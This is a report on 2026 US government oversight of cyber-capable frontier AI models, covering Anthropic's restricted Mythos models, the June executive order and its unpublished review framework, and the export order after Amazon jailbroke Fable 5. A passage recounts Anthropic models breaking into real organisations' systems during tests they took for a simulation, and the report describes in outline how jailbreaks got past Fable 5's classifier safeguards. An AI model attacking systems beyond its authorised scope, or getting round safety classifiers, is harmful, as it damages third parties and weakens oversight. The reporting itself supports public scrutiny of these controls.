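The main argument for restriction is that defenders need time to fix flaws before attackers get the model. A repair, or patch, protects people only after they install it, which can take months. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, attackers would have had it on the same day as defenders. Defenders have to close every flaw, because an attacker needs only one. Anthropic also said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model.

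Opponents of a restriction argue that it mostly hurts defenders, because attackers have other tools. More than 100 security experts made this argument in June, when they asked the government to lift its export order on Anthropic's newer models. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Many of the experts already used other models, including open-source ones, for the same work.

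Both arguments have some support, because they concern different abilities. Defenders mostly need to find flaws, which other models could already do well, while attackers also need working exploits, the area where Mythos Preview was furthest ahead. Restricting it therefore probably hindered attackers more than defenders, at least at first. Defenders still lost a model that could prove a flaw was real by exploiting it, which saves hours of checking.

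Access may also be uneven among defenders. Large technology companies have security teams and could join Glasswing early. The think tank IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* warns that open-source developers and makers of industrial control systems may have neither the money nor the access, although critical infrastructure depends on their products. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations would eventually need the most advanced tools, a number that a programme vetting its members one by one could not easily reach.

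Glasswing soon ran into a shortage of people to fix what the model found, which more access would not solve. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked the company to slow down. Anthropic said in its May report that it was following the industry custom of not disclosing flaws publicly for up to 90 days while maintainers prepare a fix, and that it expected many more patches soon. Schneier responded to the report by complaining that maintainers had patched almost nothing and that Anthropic withheld the details outsiders would need to check its claims.

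### How long the lead lasted

Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within six to twelve months. Mythos's closest rival, GPT-5.5, also appeared in April and already matched it on some tests. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones as often as the first version of Mythos Preview had.

Open-weight models matter more to the case for restriction because no developer controls who uses them. In July the AI Security Institute estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability, compared with an earlier gap of six to ten months. The most capable was GLM-5.2, which performed about as well as Anthropic's models from the previous November and February. No open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview.

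The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the old ones, and they did about equally well. Epoch AI had judged Mythos 5 only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. So roughly seven months after Anthropic declared Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, anyone could download a model of similar ability, at least for this kind of attack.

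The leading closed models had advanced further by then. On 1 December the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a much harder network, with better security and no deliberately planted weaknesses. Both OpenAI models broke into it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra needed as little as 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, again nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Even so, the result weakens one of the main reservations about the April tests, that the models could only follow a route designed for them.

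Models have also broken into real systems, in some cases by accident. In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had compromised systems at three organisations during security tests. It had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was online because of a misunderstanding with an outside partner, and the models treated real systems as part of the exercise (Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026)). The incident shows that the models' skills work outside a laboratory, but it is little evidence of how often criminals succeed with such models, because nobody meant to attack these organisations.

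The value of a seven-month lead depends on how much defenders repaired in that time. Glasswing's corporate members could assign their own engineers to repairs, as Mozilla did. Progress on open-source software was far slower. Nearly five months after the launch, Garrity counted 26,153 findings from the model. Anthropic's public ledger listed 202 as fixed, while its dashboard listed 421, and Garrity could not reconcile the two figures. On either count, maintainers had confirmed fixes for less than two percent of the findings about two months before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights became public.

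## The June 2026 executive order and the unpublished review of new models

Anthropic chose the first users of Claude Mythos Preview itself when it restricted the model in April 2026. By late June, OpenAI was launching a new model only for customers whose names it had given to the government. Congress had passed no law on the matter in that time. The change came through testing agreements, an executive order, informal requests and a review framework that the White House finished in August but did not publish.

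### The testing agreements of May

On 5 May CAISI, the model-testing body within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Under the agreements, outlined in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI would evaluate the companies' models before and after release, in classified settings if necessary. It had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. MeriTalk reported that CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

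The announcement referred to "voluntary product improvements", which a developer could make if the tests revealed a problem, but it mentioned no power to delay a release. It also called CAISI the industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial models.

CAISI's leading position did not last. Officials told it to take the announcement down soon after it appeared because the White House was still working out an executive order, according to a source quoted in Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026). The order that followed four weeks later does not mention CAISI. Officials then told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its model reviews while agencies implemented the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Those reports had been one of the few ways outsiders could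 learn what government testers found.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June. According to Tech Policy Press, some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that must approve new drugs before they can be sold. The White House had considered a 90-day review period but cut it to 30 days, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq.

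The executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), sets deadlines of 30 or 60 days for most of its tasks. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, calculated the deadline dates in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Task | Who leads | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen the defence of national security systems and Pentagon networks | Committee on National Security Systems; defence secretary | 2 July |
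| Issue security directives to civilian agencies and help states, hospitals, banks and utilities get better tools | CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency | 2 July |
| Set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities | Treasury | 2 July |
| Look for grant money for AI tools that detect vulnerabilities | White House budget office | 2 July |
| Build a classified test of hacking ability and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" | Treasury, NSA and CISA; the NSA director makes the determination | 1 August |
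| Design a voluntary review framework with developers | Treasury, NSA and CISA | 1 August |
| Widen the hiring of cybersecurity specialists | Office of Personnel Management | 1 August |

Section 2 of the order, on defending networks, responded to problems that Project Glasswing had exposed. It required CISA, which had no access to Mythos Preview in late April, to help rural hospitals and community banks obtain security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The clearinghouse would check reported flaws, keep organisations from scanning the same software twice and decide which repairs were most urgent. The order provided no new money, and the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. The White House launched the clearinghouse in mid-July.

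The first part of Section 3, which deals with new models, creates the classified test. The NSA director decides which models to designate after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA. The Commerce Department only advises, through NIST. The test measures hacking ability, so a model that is mediocre at hacking could fall outside the definition even if it is unusually helpful to someone designing a pathogen. CAISI's testers had also looked at biological and chemical dangers.

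The second part describes what developers may do if they choose to take part:

- They can ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model.
- They can let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other "trusted partners".
- They can work with the government to choose those trusted partners, who receive the model early.

The 30 days in the order come before a model's release to the trusted partners, according to the law and policy publication Just Security, although many press reports described them as a review before public release. The order does not limit how long a model may stay with those partners, so in principle it could remain with the government and a few chosen companies indefinitely. The order does not require that, and officials may never have intended it, but a developer can't rely on the wait for public release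 lasting only 30 days.

Under the third part, nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Officials therefore cannot cite section 3 as the legal basis for a licence, but section 5 leaves every agency's existing powers intact, including Commerce's power over exports. Section 5 also states that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer that objected to a designation would have to sue under another law, as Anthropic did against the Pentagon.

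Section 4 directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers or commit related crimes.

### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

Three days later, Trump also signed a memorandum on the government's own use of AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum on the same subject and organises policy under four headings.

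Under "adoption", agencies must make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to their staff "without delay". Under "adaptation", they should use many suppliers, and may customise commercial models or build their own where a commercial product is unsuitable. "Assurance" covers testing and control. "Accountability" forbids using AI to censor free speech or to conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance.

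The assurance heading turns the Pentagon's position in its dispute with Anthropic into general policy. Agencies must ensure, through contract clauses or otherwise, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that military personnel depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, had raised the same fears about Claude in court. The accountability heading bans unlawful surveillance, but this doesn't meet Anthropic's objection, because Dario Amodei had argued that existing law permits forms of AI surveillance that it ought to forbid.

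The memorandum also requires agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the four headings, including contracts on which the company is only a subcontractor. An agency head may grant a waiver of up to one year where national security requires it, and must report it to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. The permitted reasons include testing and sharing threat intelligence, so the NSA could probably have justified its use of Mythos Preview with a waiver. Crowell & Moring (2026) advised AI suppliers to expect the four headings to become contract terms.

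Most of the memorandum's deadlines fell on 3 September and 3 October. By the September date, the Pentagon had to update its directive on autonomous weapons, other officials had to write a policy on AI in national security systems, and the White House had to issue a classified annex. By the October date, agencies had to change their purchasing procedures so they could adopt new models quickly from several suppliers. They also had to arrange partnerships with willing companies to protect models from theft and from distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the protected model's answers.

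### The delayed release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, was ready five weeks before the review framework was due. The company showed its plans and the model's capabilities in advance to officials, who asked it to stagger the release because of security concerns. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff about the request on 24 June, according to The Information, and said complying was the best way to get the model to everyone soon. In a memo the next day he wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". He hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later.

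OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 began on 26 June with around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The model came in three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna. Sol was the most capable and Luna was the fast, cheap one, but OpenAI restricted all three. Partners could use them through OpenAI's developer interface and its programming tool Codex, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, while ordinary ChatGPT users had to wait.

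OpenAI described the arrangement more mildly in public than Altman had in his memo. It said that, at the government's request, it was starting with trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". It added that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI called its own situation voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's.

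A company can share its customer list with officials without needing their approval. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that a White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases. It also cited two people who said the administration was now deciding which companies could use the newest models, a decision that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves through Glasswing and OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak. Both accounts could be accurate. Even if officials never issued a formal approval, a company that had agreed to hold back its model at their request was unlikely to add a customer they objected to.

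Holmberg (2026) reported in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that OpenAI announced the release date late on 7 July. OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July, after a 13-day preview. The delay was short, and Anthropic had chosen to keep Mythos Preview from the public for much longer. The uncertainty was probably a greater burden than the delay. OpenAI could not tell customers in advance when the preview would end, because no published rule set a time limit or specified what officials needed to see first.

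Google did something similar two weeks later. On 21 July it said it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

### The framework companies saw in August

On 29 July, days before the deadline, Hess (2026) wrote in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that it was still unclear how the review would work, what counted as a frontier model, and whether the process was really voluntary. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day officials went through it with invited companies. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms attended, and the Daily Signal's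 *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) also names Google.

The public knows about the framework's contents from people who spoke anonymously to reporters after these meetings. They told Axios that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks. During the 30-day review, the models would sit in high-security environments, with detailed logs of everyone who used them and limited access for employees. If that limit applies to the developer's own staff as well as to government testers, it could be a real problem for developers, who normally keep testing and correcting a model until launch. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, and they encouraged companies to submit nearly final models rather than early versions.

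Asking for nearly finished models makes the tests more realistic, since a developer can make large changes to a model's abilities and safeguards late in training. But the tests will then reveal any problem after the company has planned its launch, when it has the most to lose from a delay.

Semafor reported that the White House had told companies it would host a public event about the framework later in August. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) appeared on the national security law site Lawfare. Conner's questions included which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments.

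The leaks answer only part of the first question, because the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, cites people familiar with the talks who said a developer and the White House might interpret the definition differently. They expected it to cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but possibly not Meta or Elon Musk's SpaceX. A company near the boundary can ask the government whether it is covered, but it can't check the answer against a published standard.

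The framework exempts open-weight models and explicitly places no restrictions on them after release. Review before release would make the most sense for these models, because no one can recall them afterwards. But the most capable ones are mostly Chinese, and a voluntary American process has little influence over their developers. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for such models. Critics in the same report feared that it would burden American closed models and give Chinese open ones an advantage. Officials said at the August meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, so the exemption may not last. The exemption became harder to justify in November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matches Mythos 5 at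 hacking.

The White House planned to give the details of the framework only to companies that take part, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Smaller developers that were not invited to the August meetings must therefore decide whether to join a process whose terms they haven't seen, and people in the industry told Semafor that some firms might stay out for that reason. Researchers and allied governments cannot judge whether the tests are any good.

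The question about other governments depends on whether they can be "trusted partners", which Axios could not establish. The European Union declined to comment and Britain did not respond. Britain has the most at stake, since its AI Security Institute depends on developers for access to new models. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra in December, so the framework has not ended this kind of cooperation. It is still unclear whether British testers may see a model before its release, or whether they now need Washington's consent.

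### What happens to a company that declines

Critics of the new system often call it "de facto licensing". The scholar Kristian Stout welcomed the order's voluntary approach, but on the day Trump signed it he warned in the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) that secret tests and federal designations could still become a gatekeeping regime that favours established companies. By the end of June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that events had confirmed the foundation's similar prediction. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, later called the framework voluntary "in name only".

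A developer that ignores the framework breaks no law, and the order sets no penalty. The government would see the model when everyone else did. The framework is therefore not a licence, in the sense of a permission without which an activity is illegal.

A developer that skips the review is still exposed under other laws to an export order like the one Commerce issued against Anthropic in June, and it loses the chance to hear the government's objections before launch. Commerce issued that order only ten days after Trump signed the executive order, which the Brennan Center notes was before the classified tests could have begun. Joining the review doesn't remove the risk, because the executive order doesn't guarantee, as an ordinary licence would, that a reviewed model will be safe from later export controls.

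Government contracts are another source of pressure. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, argues that the government can use its purchasing to require the review, even though the order disclaims any such requirement. An agency could, for example, buy only models that had gone through the review. NSPM-11 might also allow an agency to end existing contracts with a developer that refused, but this is less certain because the memorandum does not list refusing a review among its grounds, and a single refusal is hardly a repeated pattern of conduct. A developer without federal business could ignore this threat, but the leading developers all want that business.

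Industry executives told the Wall Street Journal that skipping the review would be risky, especially if someone raised safety concerns about the model afterwards. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". A board deciding whether to launch a model worth billions would take both remarks seriously, even though neither describes a legal duty.

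This is still a prediction about what the government would do, because no developer refused in the summer's main cases. OpenAI agreed to the government's request, and Google provided its model early. Commerce acted against Anthropic over a loophole in its safeguards, apparently after a tip from another company, not because Anthropic had declined a review. The first developer to refuse might face no consequences, particularly if its model caused no trouble.

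On the present evidence, "de facto licensing" fairly describes the position of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which can't prudently launch their best models over the government's objection. The phrase doesn't apply to developers of open-weight models or companies some way behind the frontier, which can release what they like. It may also make the system sound slightly better than it is, since a licensing scheme would normally have published criteria and a way to contest a refusal.

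### The administration's reasons and its critics

The administration defends the voluntary approach on economic grounds. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House fact sheet released with the order, argues that private companies lead the world in AI and that government should work with them instead of burdening them with unnecessary regulation. It contrasts this with what it calls the Biden administration's "top-down" approach, but acknowledges that more capable models raise new security problems, which agencies and companies have to address together. A voluntary process also needs no act of Congress, and the administration could set it up in two months.

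The fact sheet also said that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers". That is hard to reconcile with the GPT-5.6 preview. If officials did approve OpenAI's customers one by one, they decided which 20 or so companies could use the model two weeks before their competitors.

The White House did not respond when Semafor asked why it was keeping the framework private, and Forlini could not tell whether the reason was national security or a wish to avoid comments from outside experts. There are good reasons to keep the test itself secret. A published test would show foreign intelligence services which attacks worry the NSA most, and a developer could train its model to score just below the threshold. The order also includes a promise to protect companies' confidential information, and few companies would hand over an unreleased model without that protection.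 None of this explains why the procedure has to be secret too. The government could say who reviews a model, how long each stage lasts and how a developer can object, all without revealing anything about the test.

People with otherwise different goals objected to the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and wrote that the country can't have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. He objected to the rules being voluntary as well as secret, since the company that most needs a voluntary rule may not follow it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, expected the result to be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than anything under Biden. He worries that officials with no written limits will ask for more than a statute would allow.

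Members of Congress attacked the administration's approach as "ad-hoc" in early August (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). Mark Warner had already argued in June that testing before release should be compulsory. The Congressional Research Service was more neutral, writing that Congress could keep the voluntary approach or require testing by law. It warned that a voluntary system would leave gaps if major developers declined to join, if the definition of a covered model was too narrow or if the review was too short to find the risks. It also warned that participation would carry its own risk, because a government store of sensitive model details and vulnerability data would be an attractive target for hackers. Several bills and ideas for amending the order were already in circulation.

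The White House chose to continue with voluntary measures. In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a public "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" after a meeting with Trump. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan centred on independent audits and stronger internal controls. The signatories include Meta, which might not have to submit its models under the August framework.

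## The export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The executive order of 2 June stated that its section on new models did not authorise a mandatory licence. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed one under export law, in a letter barring Anthropic from providing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to any foreign person without a licence. Anthropic couldn't separate those users from the rest, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. Amrith Ramkumar of the Wall Street Journal told PBS that this was the first known case of the US government forcing a leading AI company to shut off its models.

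### The launch on 9 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on a Tuesday. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had its hacking safeguards lifted and went only to members of Project Glasswing. Fable 5's main protection was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that detect signs of misuse. If a classifier flagged a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than five percent of sessions and that the classifiers would sometimes flag harmless requests.

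Before the launch, participants in a bug bounty tested the safeguards for more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial, also before the launch. Anthropic said in its announcement that it was probably impossible to rule out such jailbreaks completely, and that it aimed to make them slow and expensive enough to catch in time. The company therefore launched Fable 5 expecting people to get past some of its safeguards.

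Officials knew the launch was coming. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes a person close to Anthropic who said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. Sources in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said officials had told the company that the release would be the first test case for the new executive order. Anthropic may have thought it had passed the test before launch, while officials were still watching how the company would behave afterwards.

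The administration and Anthropic already distrusted each other. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. According to the Post, the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

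### From Amazon's report to the letter

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Amazon researchers found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to provide some hacking-related help that its safeguards should have blocked, and the company notified Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials scheduled to discuss something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies.

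Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. At 1 p.m. on Friday, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company. Amodei and his colleagues argued that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could produce the same results, but they did not persuade the officials. Sy and Hudgins reported that President Trump agreed to the restrictions.

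Anthropic received Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

The "is informed" letter required Anthropic to get a licence to provide the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report republished by News Times (2026). The letter cited a regulation on exports that could serve foreign military intelligence, and a power in the Export Control Reform Act to place interim controls on emerging technology. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the interim control power before. Lutnick warned of "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic failed to comply.

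The letter said little about the reasons. According to Reuters, Lutnick feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. He did not explain how those users would get the models or what they would do with them, and Anthropic said he gave no specific details of the threat. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the military intelligence rule covers a defined set of countries, yet the letter applied to foreign persons from everywhere. Lawyers also dispute whether access to a hosted model counts as an export.

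### Why Americans lost access too

The letter did not bar Americans from using either model, but Anthropic shut both down because the order took effect immediately and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", as it later wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

A company that runs a hosted model can often tell roughly where a user is, and Anthropic already blocked access from China this way. But location doesn't reveal a user's citizenship or immigration status. A French student in Boston may use the same network as her American classmate and pay with a card from the same bank, but only the French student is a foreign person. Anthropic would have had to check passports or residence permits for a service that, by its own account, reached hundreds of millions of people.

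Restricting the models to American companies would not have been enough, because many of those companies employ engineers on temporary visas. Each customer would have had to determine which of its employees the order covered and block their access to the models. The order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom needed the models for their work.

Anthropic could apply for a licence but had no realistic chance of getting one that evening. If it had kept the models running while it worked out who its users were, it might have broken the law every time a foreign person received an answer. A complete shutdown was the only quick way to be sure of complying.

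Commerce may well have expected this result. Hours earlier, officials had asked Anthropic to take both models down, and a rule about foreign persons had the same effect. It also let the government say it had only restricted exports.

### The rival accounts

The government's version comes mostly from unnamed officials and from David Sacks, the president's adviser. Sacks posted his account on X the next day, and *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) summarises it. Anthropic published its own statements, and people close to the company added details anonymously.

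| Point in dispute | Officials and Sacks | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| First contact | Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to get the company to withdraw the model | The government called at 1 p.m. with a 90-minute deadline and had given no earlier warning |
| The request | Fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model | Withdraw both models, with no details of the threat |
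| Anthropic's response | It brushed the concern aside and refused to do either | It never refused to fix anything |
| Reaching Amodei | The company said he was at a wellness retreat and unavailable | There was no retreat, and executives were in touch within 15 minutes |
| Severity | The jailbreak opened up the hacking abilities of Mythos | The finding was narrow, and other public models could do the same |

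A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" had led to the export controls. Sacks wrote that the administration had acted "reluctantly" and that its earlier disputes with the company had not influenced the decision. He accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety, although it had long presented itself as the safety-conscious developer.

In both versions, Anthropic did not withdraw Fable 5 when officials asked, but they differ on whether it also refused to repair the model. Anthropic later blocked the jailbreak with a new classifier, which it announced on 30 June, so a proper repair within 90 minutes was probably not possible. The only way to meet the deadline on Friday afternoon was to take the models down.

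Officials had a reasonable complaint about that choice. In April Anthropic had said publicly that a model of this kind was too dangerous to release without strong safeguards. When a major partner reported a weakness in the safeguards, the company could have paused Fable 5 for a few days while it investigated, which would have been much less disruptive than the shutdown that followed. Anthropic replied that every developer's safeguards have such weaknesses, and that requiring a recall for each one would "essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers".

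Officials may also have had a reason they did not give the company. Semafor, cited by Tom's Hardware, reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access when the two sides discussed the jailbreak. If the suspicion was important, Friday's talks addressed the wrong problem, and no repair to Fable 5 would have fully resolved the White House's concern.

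### What anyone outside checked

Outsiders looked most closely at Anthropic's claim that the jailbreak was minor. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and once helped the Pentagon set up its bug bounty programme, read Amazon's report. She told Axios that officials' reaction seemed "way out of line" with what Amazon had found. She thought the researchers had asked for the sort of help that defenders need every day. Anthropic had brought her in and given her the report, so she wasn't neutral, but Ramkumar said many other experts who had seen it also thought the government had overreacted. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reports that the administration cast Moussouris as a "radical Democrat", which doesn't address her technical argument.

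Anthropic itself tested the second half of its claim, which concerned other models. It reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's report. Amazon's report also demonstrated how to exploit one flaw, and all eight models that Anthropic tested could reproduce the demonstration, including its small and cheap Haiku 4.5. Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook who had spoken with the technical staff involved, agreed that the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. He and Moussouris relied on the report and on conversations, which are weaker evidence than an independent repeat of the comparison.

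If Anthropic's results are right, what Amazon had obtained so far was available elsewhere. But officials could still worry that the same approach, with more effort, would unlock abilities that only a Mythos-class model has. Anthropic said that this had not happened and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. CyberScoop likewise reported that experts thought the research had not shown access to the dangerous new capabilities that worried officials.

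The government has not published the evidence for its position. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said this was CAISI's job, S&P Global (2026) reported. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both statements could be true, because strong safeguards might still be too weak for such a capable model. CAISI had stopped publishing its model evaluations, so outsiders have only Kessler's and Anthropic's descriptions of its work.

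Kessler also confirmed that Commerce had not put the order through an interagency review, and said that the law did not require one. The State, Defense and Energy departments would take part in deciding an ordinary licence application.

A month earlier, four members of Congress, two from each party, had asked Lutnick about the evidence in a list of twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked who had tested the model, whether other available models had the same abilities, and whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to fix the problem first. Many of the answers were still not public in late July, when Rasser wrote in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) that it was unclear whether any third party had validated the technical claims. Rasser's main criticism is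 that the government had no trusted procedure for checking one company's claim about another company's product, which applies even if the government was right about the danger.

### What the shutdown cost

Customers had no time to prepare. Legion LegalTech, which sells legal technology, sued the government on 23 June and called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). As a plaintiff, Legion had reason to stress the harm, and Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout. But customers who had built on Fable 5 had to move their work to a weaker model or a competitor, without knowing for how long.

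Security experts organised against the order within two days. Stamos led an open letter to Lutnick and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Reuters counted more than 80 signatories, ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026) more than 100, and Axios nearly 150. The counts probably differ because people kept signing on the letter's website. The signatories asked for an "open, scientific and transparent process" for judging AI risks in future. They argued that the order mostly hurt defenders and warned that Chinese models were only months behind. According to SC Media, they also denied that the work involved in the jailbreak was an offensive capability. Some experts feared a lasting effect on the industry, because developers trying to avoid similar orders might remove abilities that defenders need.

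Some NSA analysts were also told they could no longer use Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). The agency's red teams had been using Mythos through Project Glasswing, and their authority to use it ended when that access did. One source thought the NSA might still use earlier versions under other arrangements. The order was meant to keep foreign military intelligence away from the model, but it disrupted work at an American intelligence agency that had reportedly pushed for export controls.

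Allied governments and companies learned that Washington could cut off a product they relied on, or hoped to rely on, without warning. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and a reason for the European Union to build up its own AI industry.

Anthropic had recently raised money at a $965 billion valuation and had filed confidentially to go public. Investors would now have to consider that the government might shut down the company's best product in an afternoon. The order also put the voluntary testing system at risk. A legal expert quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* asked why a developer would cooperate with government testers if it thought their results were wrong and the consequences could be this severe.

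### The partial easing of 26 June

Anthropic's senior technical staff travelled to Washington over the first weekend and met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June. Herrera and Nolan reported that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. Press accounts said officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible with current methods. By Thursday the two sides were reportedly discussing a more achievable goal, a joint way of judging which jailbreaks are serious.

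Anthropic also changed its negotiator. Amodei stepped back, and co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other senior officials. People familiar with the talks said the change reduced friction, according to Fortune (2026).

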